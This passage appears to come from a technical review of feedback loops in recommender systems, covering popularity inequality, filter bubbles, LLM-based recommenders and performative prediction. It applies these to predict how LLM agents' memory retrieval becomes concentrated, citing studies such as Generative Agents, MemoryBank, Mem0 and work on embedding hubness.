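Each world produced about 17 downloads per song in the first experiment and 21 in the second. With such small numbers, luck alone would create some inequality even among equally good songs. Salganik and colleagues therefore compared the worlds with random halves of the independent group, each about the size of one world. In both experiments, all eight worlds had higher Gini coefficients than the independent group, and the difference was statistically significant. The coefficients were fairly stable by the end, so more participants would probably not have changed the result much.

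Different worlds also produced different hits, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among the independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. This resembles Pólya's urn, except that quality restricted the range of outcomes.

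Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, where the list was in order of popularity. This comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment because the layout and the participants also changed. Women and girls made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the difference in recruitment had a substantial effect.

The experiments' totals suggest that the download counts acted mainly by changing which songs people tried. In the first experiment, 30% of listens led to a download in the worlds, where people saw the counts, and 29% in the independent group, where they did not. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. These averages could hide differences between songs.

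False popularity can have the same effect as real popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity so that unpopular songs appeared successful. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

The website did not personalise anything, so these experiments isolate the effect of displaying popularity. Most people listened to no more than one song and downloaded none, and nobody could take part twice. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews.

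### Evidence from live platforms

Lucherini and colleagues cite figures that attribute 70% of YouTube views in 2018 and 80% of Netflix viewing hours in 2016 to recommendations. Researchers disagree about whether this narrows what people consume.

Lucherini and colleagues point to several quantitative studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a system keeps showing people more of what they have already seen. Ethnographic studies, which observe people closely, have tended to reach different conclusions. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) cites work that found echo chambers in online shopping, media and social networks.

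Studies may disagree partly because those that look at one moment can miss an effect that builds up over many rounds of feedback. Platforms also differ, and outsiders often can't repeat a study because the data belong to the company. Even where a platform's users are in echo chambers, the recommender may not be the cause, since people also choose their own friends and sources.

The amount of narrowing could also depend on how much people rely on recommendations. In a mathematical model by Xu and colleagues, a user who picks only recommended items eventually gets items from a single group of similar ones permanently, which doesn't happen to a user who ignores the recommendations. Real users follow some recommendations and ignore others. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2020 simulation by J. Zhang, Adomavicius and others in which heavier reliance on recommendations made the items simulated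 users consumed more relevant but less diverse, and slowed the system's gains in accuracy.

A randomised trial would separate the recommender's effect from users' own habits, but an ordinary trial can miss the feedback loop. If a platform gives a new algorithm to 1% of its users but trains it on everyone's clicks, 99% of the training data still come from the old algorithm. Researchers then learn little about what would happen if all the data came from the new one.

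### Why the measures disagree

Some of the conflicting results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose four friends each play four songs a week. At first they all play the same four hits, one from each of four genres. Then a recommender learns each friend's favourite genre and suggests four songs from it, different for each person.

Each friend's listening has narrowed from four genres to one. But the group now plays 16 different songs instead of four, and no two friends play the same song. The Gini coefficient over those 16 songs falls from 0.75 to 0. Researchers studying individuals would find a filter bubble, while those studying the market would find that the recommender had helped less popular music. If the change were reversed, each person's taste would appear to broaden while the group converged on four songs.

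Recommenders that produce similar overlap between users can also differ in how unequally items are used. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, matrix factorization and content filtering homogenised users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization led to more unequal use of items.

An algorithm can score well on one measure of popularity bias and poorly on another. Holzleitner and colleagues found that the algorithm iALS recommended relatively few blockbusters on both the larger film dataset and Epinions, but it also almost never recommended the least popular items. Because it concentrates on the middle of the catalogue, it looks like one of the least biased algorithms by average popularity but one of the worst by coverage of rarely chosen items.

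The answer also depends on what a recommender is compared with. Chaney and colleagues compare each system with ideal recommendations, Holzleitner and colleagues follow each algorithm over time, and Salganik and colleagues compare people who saw download counts with people who did not. A recommender could show people a narrower range than it did a year ago and still expose them to more than they would have found by themselves. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed earlier simulations of recommenders and similar systems and found almost no consistency in the measures used.

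### Recommenders built on language models

Most recommenders represent each item by a single label and score it. Generative recommenders describe an item by a short series of codes, from coarse to fine, and produce the codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. A preference for one code can affect every item that shares it, so such a system might spread exposure across more items or concentrate it on fewer.

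*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two traditional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The language model Qwen3-8B simulated 4,905 users for office products and 19,412 for toys and games, all based on real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every simulated user five products, the user chose one, and the recommender was then retrained.

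The table gives the average Jaccard index between different users' lists in the last cycle. Two lists of five products score 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two.

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

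Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow less. The office data support this, but in the toys data, OneRec, which is built on a large language model, finished with the highest overlap of the four recommenders.

In OneRec's results on toys, individual users saw a wider range of products, but different users' lists became slightly more alike. At the finest level of product categories, the variety in each user's list stayed at about one and a half times its starting value. Overlap between users rose from about 0.048 to a peak of 0.103, then fell to 0.057. In every other case, the variety in users' lists ended below its starting level.

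Among versions of OneRec with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger ones kept using a wider range of codes and were less likely to lose access to niche products. Codes derived from users' behaviour led to more narrowing than codes derived from the meaning of product descriptions, perhaps because behaviour already contains popularity bias.

Language models can also produce the data from which an ordinary recommender learns. Park and colleagues tested two such systems using GPT-4o. In LLMRec, the model writes profiles of users and items, and in Cold-Item Aug, it invents interactions for items that nobody has used yet. They also tested A-LLMRec, in which the older open model OPT-6.7B writes the recommendations itself. Each system ran for five periods on data about films, books and local businesses, and the simulation counted every recommended item as consumed.

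On all three datasets, LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug recommended items that were more popular than the ones people had chosen, even though Cold-Item Aug is meant to help unused items. A-LLMRec left the bias toward popular items unchanged or slightly reduced it, but between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were items that did not exist, which may have made its lists look more diverse. Overall, the excess popularity grew from the first period to the last.

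A-LLMRec also came to rely on its own output. Its prompt contains the user's history, which gradually fills with items the system recommended earlier. Park and colleagues looked at which item in the history received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, that item was one the system had recommended.

In a second version, half of the new interactions came from users' real behaviour. The share of users for whom the system's own item came first fell to between 45% and 65%. On the film data, A-LLMRec's recall (the fraction of relevant items it finds) rose by 24% over the five periods, compared with a fall of up to 6% in the fully closed loop.

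Real interactions probably help both by diluting the system's output and by adding new information about what people like, but the results don't separate these effects. The attention figures also need a baseline, because an item from the system is more likely to come first when such items make up most of the history. Popularity bias and invented content persisted in the mixed version, generally at lower levels.

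In one experiment, a feedback loop did not increase popularity bias. In *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) connected two agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One recommended a music artist and gave a reason, and the other played the user and accepted or rejected the suggestion. After a rejection, both agents stored the suggestion and the reasons in memory and tried again, for at most four rounds. On data from the music service Last.fm, the later rounds included more of the less popular artists.

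The design helps explain this result. The exchange ends as soon as the user agent accepts a suggestion, so the memory contains only rejected ones. If the recommender starts with a popular artist, the stored feedback pushes it towards something else. In loops that narrow, the system uses successful recommendations as evidence for similar ones. Cai and colleagues' loop also covers only a single recommendation and retrains nothing, so it provides little evidence about months of use.

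Popularity can also influence recommendations through a language model's training. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) suggests that a model which writes headlines as recommendations may fall back on popular ones it has memorised. If people click on those headlines and the clicks enter later training data, headlines that were already popular would gain new exposure. The experiment did not include such a loop.

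### Do corrections last?

Researchers usually test a correction for popularity bias once, on fixed data. In a loop, the correction has to keep working as the data change, and it causes part of that change. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two methods over their 50 rounds. Both reorder a finished list, and a weight between 0 and 1 controls how far the new order may depart from the original ranking.

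The first method, xQuAD, divides the catalogue into popular and less popular items and gives extra credit to the less popular ones. The popular group is the smallest set of items that accounts for 80% of all interactions. Calibration instead is meant to give each user the same mix of popular and unpopular items as in that user's history.

On the larger film dataset, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but they needed weights of 0.6 or 0.8 to make a notable difference. On Epinions, their effect was sometimes small even at those weights. For BPRMF, an algorithm with a strong popularity bias, the gap in performance between popular and unpopular items could still grow over time.

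xQuAD was often better than calibration at bringing in rarely chosen items. One possible reason is that the loop changes calibration's target. If early recommendations fill a user's history with popular items, calibration will later aim for a more popular mix.

Another approach is to correct the data before training the model on them. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the observations to offset the recommender's influence could both reduce homogenisation and increase the value users got. They also advise services to log what the recommender was doing alongside users' behaviour, because it is hard to separate the two afterwards from clicks alone.

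## What do these findings predict for agent memory, and where does the comparison fail?

Research on urns, bandits and recommenders leads to six predictions about agents with memory. Each depends on a condition that only some memory systems meet.

### Six predictions

1. The agent's use of its entries becomes more concentrated than its tasks require. For this to happen, past use must raise the chance of future use. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* gives the example of MemoryBank, which lets memories fade but strengthens them when the agent recalls them. Feng and colleagues describe a retriever that saves a language model's relevance scores and requests fewer new ones as they accumulate, which could give early judgments a lasting influence. Plain similarity search over an unchanging store has no such mechanism. It may use entries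 unevenly, but the inequality should stop growing if the mix of tasks is stable. A test would compare the agent with a copy whose scores and store are frozen, on the same tasks.

2. Early luck makes repeated runs diverge, so that identical agents with identical starting stores end up favouring different entries. This requires several entries of similar merit, early results that vary by chance, and a score that preserves those results. Under MemRL's update rule old results fade, so early luck should matter less than under a lifetime average. Because any two runs differ somewhat, the test is whether runs with usage-based scores differ more than runs without them.

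3. Greedier ranking concentrates use faster. A retriever is greedier if it gives more weight to learned usefulness, returns fewer entries or leaves less to chance. The ranking must respond to feedback, which MemRL's does not when λ is zero. Store size may matter too. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged a fixed catalogue, the simulated user's interests degenerated faster under the two oracles, but more slowly under random choice and the two exploring algorithms.

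4. Exploration and fresh entries slow the concentration. The exploration has to continue after the first few tasks, and the new entries have to reach the context, which they may never do if they start with low scores. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests showing more varied content when it is uncertain what a user will engage with. The equivalent for an agent is to expose entries whose value is still uncertain.

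5. Logs of past retrievals flatter the entries that the retriever already favours. This follows if outcomes exist only for exposed entries and someone then uses those outcomes to judge the memory. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that feedback on recommended items distorts the model when it enters the training data, and distorts the evaluation when it enters the test set. Company matters as well as frequency, because an item's results depend on which alternatives appeared beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) treats a model as resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of exposure does not affect its eventual rankings. One could test an agent's memory by exposing neglected entries on randomly chosen tasks and checking whether the ranking changes.

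6. Agents that share one store become more alike in what they do. They must retrieve the same entries, follow them, and work on similar tasks. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that too much sharing leads to correlated mistakes, while too little prevents agents from learning from each other.

The prediction about shared stores needs an especially careful control, because copies of one model resemble each other before they share anything. In a study of group discussion, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) also ran each group's 25 agents alone, so that each agent read only its own writing. Only the loss of variety beyond what occurred in the solo runs counts as an effect of the group. For memory, the equivalent control is agents with private stores.

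Research cited in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also appears to be counterevidence, because sharing produced a more diverse pool of memories and better results on open-ended tasks. However, agents can become more alike even when the pool they draw on becomes more varied.

### Entries that copy other entries

Jiang and colleagues' analysis assumes that items are independent. This is reasonable for many catalogues, such as a film catalogue, but not for an agent's store, because the agent writes the items itself and what it writes depends partly on what it has just read.

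This matters for their proposed remedy, a growing pool with a limit on how often each item is exposed. Suppose an agent can expose each entry only ten times, but writes a paraphrase after every use. When the original reaches its limit, the store contains ten paraphrases, which together allow another hundred uses of the same lesson. Every entry stays within its limit, but the advice the agent receives becomes no more varied.

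Self-written entries therefore make it less likely that fresh entries will slow concentration. They make it more likely that use will concentrate, if all paraphrases of a lesson are counted as a single entry.

Researchers disagree about how much variety a model adds when it writes. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 language models each gave 50 answers to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models, so having another model write entries may add less variety than one would hope.

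Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the original study's main similarity threshold. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river, but the full set included 37 different comparisons. Changing the prompt also increased variety, which suggests that an agent's instructions for writing memory entries could affect how varied those entries are.

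Similar entries are not necessarily harmful. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) examined 805 saved stores and found that average similarity did not reliably predict falling accuracy. New entries can also contain information from outside the loop, such as an error message the agent has never seen. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) builds entries from actions the agent could have taken but didn't, after evaluating what they would have achieved. The prediction about fresh entries should hold better for stores with entries like these than for stores of reworded advice.

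### A reader without lasting tastes

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, each click changes the user's taste, which affects how the user responds to the next recommendation. An agent's model has fixed weights, so the thousandth exposure to a memory entry has the same effect on it as the first, if everything else in the context is the same. Deleting the entry and everything derived from it should therefore end its influence on later tasks, whereas a person who has come to love cooking videos keeps that taste when the videos stop.

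This weakens the prediction of lasting divergence between runs only to the extent that the prediction depends on changing tastes. In the urn and bandit models, counts and scores alone make early luck permanent, and an agent's memory store can preserve both.

The model may also ignore what it reads. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the memories of four agent systems, using 13 language models in all. The agents depended heavily on raw records of past attempts, but replacing the condensed lessons with meaningless symbols made little difference on most tasks. Prior knowledge also affects whether a model copies what is in memory. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, when every record in the store gave the same false answer, the chance of copying it was 71% for the facts the models knew least well and 41% for those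 they knew best.

A shared store should therefore make agents more alike if it contains raw records than if it contains general rules, and the store should have less effect on subjects the model already knows well. Agents can also keep retrieving the same few condensed lessons with hardly any effect on their behaviour. But an entry that the agent ignores may still gain or lose credit depending on whether the task succeeds, and that credit is unrelated to the entry's merit. This strengthens the prediction that early luck makes runs diverge.

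### Loops through the world and loops inside the store

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In their theory, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. Retraining means repeatedly choosing the model that best fits the data from the previous model's deployment.

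A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data it causes. A stable model isn't always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a coin has two equally common settings. The forecast for heads is 1/2 + θ in one setting and 1/2 − θ in the other, and the forecast affects the true chance of heads. If the true chances are 1/2 ± (0.1 + 0.3θ), the forecast is stable when θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, or about 0.14. But the average squared error is smallest at θ = 0.25, because a larger θ makes the coin more predictable. By analogy, a memory store whose rankings have stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one.

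Retraining settles down if the world reacts weakly enough. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

ε · β / γ

where ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the ratio is below 1, the model converges. At 1 or above, there are cases in which it never does.

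Performative prediction helps to separate two kinds of agent loop. In the first, the agent changes something outside itself and then observes the result, as when a coding agent edits a program and runs later tests on the edited version. In the second, the agent saves an answer and retrieves it for the next question, so the loop can continue without any outside reaction. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* argues that the theory does not apply to this second kind, which depends on how a single model reads its own records.

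The original theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. An agent's memory breaks this assumption, because the same retriever finds different entries after a thousand tasks. Later work relaxes the assumption. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the population's current state, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model deployed so far. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that generative models trained on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough. The theory therefore covers some loops in which a system learns from its own output, but in those loops a model retrains on a large body of data, so chance variations mostly average out. An agent reads only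 a few records at a time, so chance has more influence on each step, which is another reason to expect repeated runs to diverge.

Feedback loops that pass through the outside world sometimes correct themselves. A traffic forecast that recommends an empty road can fill it with cars. Likewise, if many agents follow a note naming the least busy server, that server becomes busy and the note's score should fall. This weakens the prediction that use will concentrate on a few notes. A loop that stays inside the memory store has no outside reaction to limit it.

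### Tasks and checks from outside

Most agents don't choose their tasks, so some of their data comes from outside the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a similar situation, in which a share w of the data comes from outside and the system influences the rest. The ratio that governs convergence then falls from εβ/γ to (1 − w) · εβ/γ. A loop with a ratio of 1.5 isn't guaranteed to settle, but if half of its data comes from outside, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a quarter each round. If the outside data changes quickly, however, the stable model keeps moving.

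Tasks that come from outside the agent mainly limit how widely one memory entry is retrieved. If the retriever considers similarity, a note about tax returns will rarely reach the context during a chess game, however high its usefulness score. The store then behaves like many small urns, one for each kind of task, which weakens the prediction that a few entries will dominate the whole store. Early luck may matter more within each kind of task, because the agent has fewer attempts to correct it. An agent that does 1,000 tasks of 100 kinds averages only ten attempts at each, too few to reliably distinguish an entry that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time.

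Some agents choose their own tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes one that fills an empty memory through its own exploration and practice projects. Even an agent with assigned tasks chooses its steps, which determine much of what it observes.

Agents can also get better feedback than clicks. A coding agent can run tests, and a theorem-proving agent can check a proof. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how much even a weak link to true quality can help. Suppose that an observed outcome equals 0.1 times an item's quality plus twice the system's own prediction. Retraining without any restraint doubles the influence of the old prediction every round. With a penalty on large predictions, set at 4 in this example, the update becomes

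new prediction = (0.1 · quality + 2 · old prediction) / (1 + 4)

The old prediction now loses 60% of its influence each round, and the predictions settle at one thirtieth of the true quality. They are far too small but still rank the items correctly. If quality had no effect on the outcome, the predictions would all shrink to zero and could not be used to rank the items.

By analogy, the predictions that retrieval will concentrate on a few entries and that early luck will last are less likely to hold when reliable tests score the entries. They are more likely to hold when the agent grades itself and the grade mostly reflects the model's existing opinion. But Hardt's proof requires that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. Top-k retrieval can violate this condition by never exposing some entries, and no test can score an entry that the agent never uses. Good tests therefore do little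 to weaken the prediction that logs overstate the value of favoured entries. Accurate new feedback may also fail to undo earlier errors. In *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), altered scores in an agent's history led to worse final choices even though the agent kept receiving fresh measurements.

### Running the same history twice

Recommender researchers can rarely observe two separate loops on the same platform. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to some of its users. The control group also began to consume more recent content, because its algorithm learned from the same pool of data. Sharing data can even reverse a comparison, making a greedy algorithm that performs badly alone appear better than an exploring one, because it learns from the other's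 experiments without the losses that come from running them. Keeping the data separate would avoid this, but it would leave each algorithm with less to learn from and add engineering work.

An experimenter can make two copies of an agent's memory store, give each a different retrieval rule and run the same tasks on both. This makes the prediction about early luck directly testable. Replaying a task with a neglected entry also supplies the outcome missing from the logs, so one-sided logs do less harm. Being able to run these experiments doesn't make narrowing any more or less likely.

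Exact copies can be hard to make. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. Comparing the restored copies with each other showed no differences, but comparing them with the original run showed differences in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

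Models that run on a company's servers may also give different answers to the same input. Xu and colleagues therefore query the model twice under each condition and subtract the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. Before a replay, an experimenter can restore a test environment from a snapshot, but cannot undo effects on people, such as a customer having read the agent's email. Replay therefore suits loops inside the memory store better than loops that pass through the outside world.

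## How unevenly do agents use their memories?

Several memory systems have a rule by which past use raises the chance of future use. The best-known version dates from 2023.

### Recency that restarts at each retrieval

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated small town with 25 characters, all run by the language model gpt-3.5-turbo. Each character stored what it saw and did as short sentences, along with the time it created each memory and the time it last retrieved it. To choose memories for a new situation, the program scored every one of them:

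score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave the memory when it was created, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Recency depends on h, the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory:

recency = 0.995^h

After 100 unused hours this term has fallen to about 0.61, while a rival that the character has just retrieved is back at 1.

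The program then rescales each of the three terms so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This can make small differences in recency decisive. If the least recently retrieved memory was last retrieved 100 hours ago, rescaling lowers its recency from 0.61 to 0. To outrank a memory retrieved a moment ago, it must lead by more than one point on importance and relevance combined, and one point is the entire gap between the most and least relevant memories in the store. If the longest time since retrieval is only ten hours, the raw values range from 0.95 to 1, but rescaling still widens that gap to a full point.

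However, the advantage doesn't accumulate with repeated retrieval as it would in Pólya's urn, where every draw adds another ball. A memory keeps its lead only while new situations continue to prompt its retrieval. New observations also start with high recency, so a busy character constantly creates memories that compete with older ones.

*Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* calls this scoring rule the de facto default for agents. LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, part of a widely used programming library, also counts hours from an item's last access rather than its creation, so frequently accessed items stay "fresh". Redis' *Recency boost*, a feature of a memory server, has one term that falls with time since creation and another that falls with time since last access. Together, the two terms have a default weight of 0.2, against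 0.8 for similarity.

Separating when an entry was written from when it was last accessed makes sense because agents often need new information. *AgentIR* (2026) examined LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For three types of question, the median position of the sessions containing the answer was within the most recent 20% to 27% of the history. This is a reason to favour newly written entries, but a rule based on last access also favours old entries that the agent happened to retrieve recently, which this finding doesn't support.

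A stronger rule multiplies the score instead of adding to it. Mem0's *Memory Decay*, an optional feature of a commercial memory service, multiplies the score of a just-retrieved memory by 1.5 and that of a memory idle for many months by 0.3. Because 1.5 is five times 0.3, the factor can outweigh relevance, although Mem0 describes the limits as narrow enough that it never does. For example, an idle memory with a relevance score of 0.80 drops to 0.24 and ranks below a just-retrieved one whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Every memory that a search returns gets the boost, whether or not the agent uses it. The idle memory stays in the store but can fall off the list the agent receives, because Mem0 shortens the list after applying the factor.

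### Survival and standing

Use can also decide which memories survive. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a store that it searches by similarity alone, so past use has no direct effect on the ranking. Each memory fades according to

R = e^(−t/S)

where R is retention, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled the memory and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, which makes the chatbot less likely to forget the memory.

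If t counts days, a memory the chatbot has never recalled has a retention of 5% after three days. A memory with four recalls has a strength of 5, and three days after the last of them its retention is still 55%. This advantage does accumulate, because each recall makes the memory fade more slowly and so leaves more time for the next recall. Zhong and colleagues call the model exploratory and highly simplified. Their main test used 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversation, and ten days is too short to show whether a store run this way narrows over months.

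The experience-amortized reranker of Feng and colleagues is closer to a recommender system. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads a query together with a memory and rates the memory's relevance from 0 to 1. Rating all 200 candidates for every query is expensive, so the system does this only for the first ten queries in each conversation. It then rates fewer and fewer, down to 35, and estimates the others:

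estimated relevance = μ + αᵢ + βₜ + pᵢ · zₜ

Here μ is the overall average, and βₜ adjusts for queries to which many memories are relevant. The product pᵢ · zₜ measures how well the learned profile of memory i fits that of query t. The term αᵢ is a bias for memory i that is the same for every query. Recommenders use the same term to account for a film that most people rate highly, whatever their tastes. If two memories fit a query's profile equally well, the one with the higher αᵢ gets the higher estimate.

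Feng and colleagues tested the method on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, using GPT-4o-mini to write and grade the answers. With ten memories in the context, the method reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for plain similarity search. Having the small model rate every candidate raised accuracy to 91.6% but required about four times as many ratings. The method selected roughly half of those ten memories using estimated rather than direct ratings.

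Getting into the context doesn't raise a memory's αᵢ, because the ratings come before the answer and don't depend on it. After the first ten queries, half of each rating budget also goes to randomly chosen candidates with lower similarity. The bias αᵢ is therefore closer to an average of the memory's past relevance than to a count of how often it was selected. It could still favor the wrong memories if the agent's work changes, because a memory that suited the early queries keeps a high αᵢ until enough new ratings outweigh the old ones.

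A proposed extension could create a stronger loop. It would use αᵢ to reconsider memories that similarity search had missed, but a memory has an αᵢ only if the small model has rated it before. Feng and colleagues didn't test this extension, and their store stayed fixed throughout each conversation.

### Vectors that are close to everything

Retrieval can be very uneven without any of these rules. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points. With many dimensions, a few points appear in very many nearest-neighbour lists while others appear in none. This effect, called hubness, doesn't need feedback, because it is present in a fixed set of vectors before any retrieval.

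Averaging similarity over queries helps to explain this. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity of query q and entry x is q · x, and its average over all queries is q̄ · x, where q̄ is the average query vector. An entry that points in roughly the same direction as q̄ therefore starts with an advantage for queries in general, much like a memory with a high αᵢ.

When a retriever returns only a few entries, a modest advantage of this kind greatly increases how often an entry is retrieved. Suppose each entry's similarity is normally distributed across queries, and the retriever returns ten of 1,000 entries. A typical entry is retrieved for 1% of queries. An entry whose average similarity is one standard deviation higher is retrieved for about 9%, and one that is two standard deviations higher for about 37%.

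*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) measured the effect in sets of 500 random vectors with 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, similarities became harder to tell apart, and the Gini coefficient of the neighbour counts rose. Text embeddings commonly have 768 to 3,072 dimensions, but they also have topics and other structure that random vectors lack, so these simulations don't show how strong hubness will be in a real store.

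*HypRAG* (2026) tested retrieval on 100,000 web passages, using 6,980 queries that each returned ten passages. Even random selection would leave about 50% of the passages unretrieved, because the queries returned only 69,800 results in total. An ordinary embedding model left 74% unretrieved. A model built to spread its vectors out left 62%, but the same model left 97% when it represented each passage by the vector of a single special token. Hubness therefore depends heavily on how a system computes its embeddings. In a separate case study on a television manual, the embedding model GTE returned the same generic passages about picture quality and antennas for every question.

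Some memories help with many queries, so frequent retrieval may be justified for some hubs. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have developed many ways to reduce hubness but have paid little attention to whether it is always harmful.

Hubness and usage-based scores can also reinforce each other. In a memory store, the geometry of the vectors can give a hub the early lead that a colour gets by luck in the urn models, because the hub will be among the first entries retrieved. Under a rule like Mem0's, frequent retrieval would then keep the hub's multiplier high.

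### Repetition in a frozen store

This kind of unevenness makes counts from working agents hard to interpret. *Tessera* (Fang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recorded which memories an agent based on GPT-5-mini retrieved while answering LoCoMo questions and handling customer-service tasks. The memory stores did not change during the measurement, yet only about 1% of the memory text placed in the context for LoCoMo was new, meaning that it had not appeared in an earlier request from the same conversation. For customer service, 21% was new.

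These figures measure repetition rather than how unevenly the agent uses its records. The LoCoMo test had 642 requests, each returning up to 15 records, which allows up to 9,630 retrievals from the stores of just four conversations. With that many retrievals, almost any retrieval rule would soon return some of the same records again. The customer-service test had only 219 requests, which may be one reason more of its text was new.

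### Counting use in artificial worlds

Song and Cai directly studied how use is distributed across an agent's memories. Their agents move through artificial networks of 100, 500 or 1,000 states. After each step, the agent records the state, the action and the next state. It later retrieves these records to predict where an action will lead. The study uses six types of network, which differ in how their links are arranged. In a scale-free network, for example, a few states have very many links.

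The first tests used a random walker, which needs no language model. In networks of 1,000 states, the most-used 10% of memories received about 79% to 80% of all accesses, and the Gini coefficient was between 0.79 and 0.82. In networks of 100 states, the coefficient was between 0.40 and 0.61.

Small counts could explain part of this difference. If all entries are equally likely to be used, chance alone produces a Gini coefficient of about 0.18 when entries average ten uses each, and about 0.52 when they average one. Larger networks will therefore look more unequal unless the walks lengthen in proportion.

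A second test compared retrieval methods for the same random walker. The table shows the Gini coefficient of memory access in five types of network.

| Retrieval rule | Uniform | Exponential | Scale-free | Modular | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Uniform choice, ignoring frequency | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Favours recent | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
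| Favours frequent | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In four of the five networks, most of the increase came from retrieval itself, and favouring frequently used memories added little. In the scale-free network, the two rules that don't favour frequently used memories kept 92% to 94% of the Gini coefficient. In the mixed network, however, favouring these memories accounted for more than half of the increase. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

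The Gini coefficient can be insensitive to changes in the use of the most-used memories. In the scale-free network, the most-used memory received 17 times as many accesses as the median one under uniform choice. Favouring frequently used memories raised this to 38 times, but the Gini coefficient rose only from 0.60 to 0.63.

The environment causes some of the inequality. A random walker keeps returning to well-connected states, whatever its memory does. Song and Cai define use mainly by visits, so a state's count goes up when the agent arrives there, even if the record of that state never reaches the context. The counts in the retrieval test presumably include retrievals too, since switching retrieval off shouldn't change where a random walker goes. If so, the coefficients without retrieval would measure the inequality due to the network and chance.

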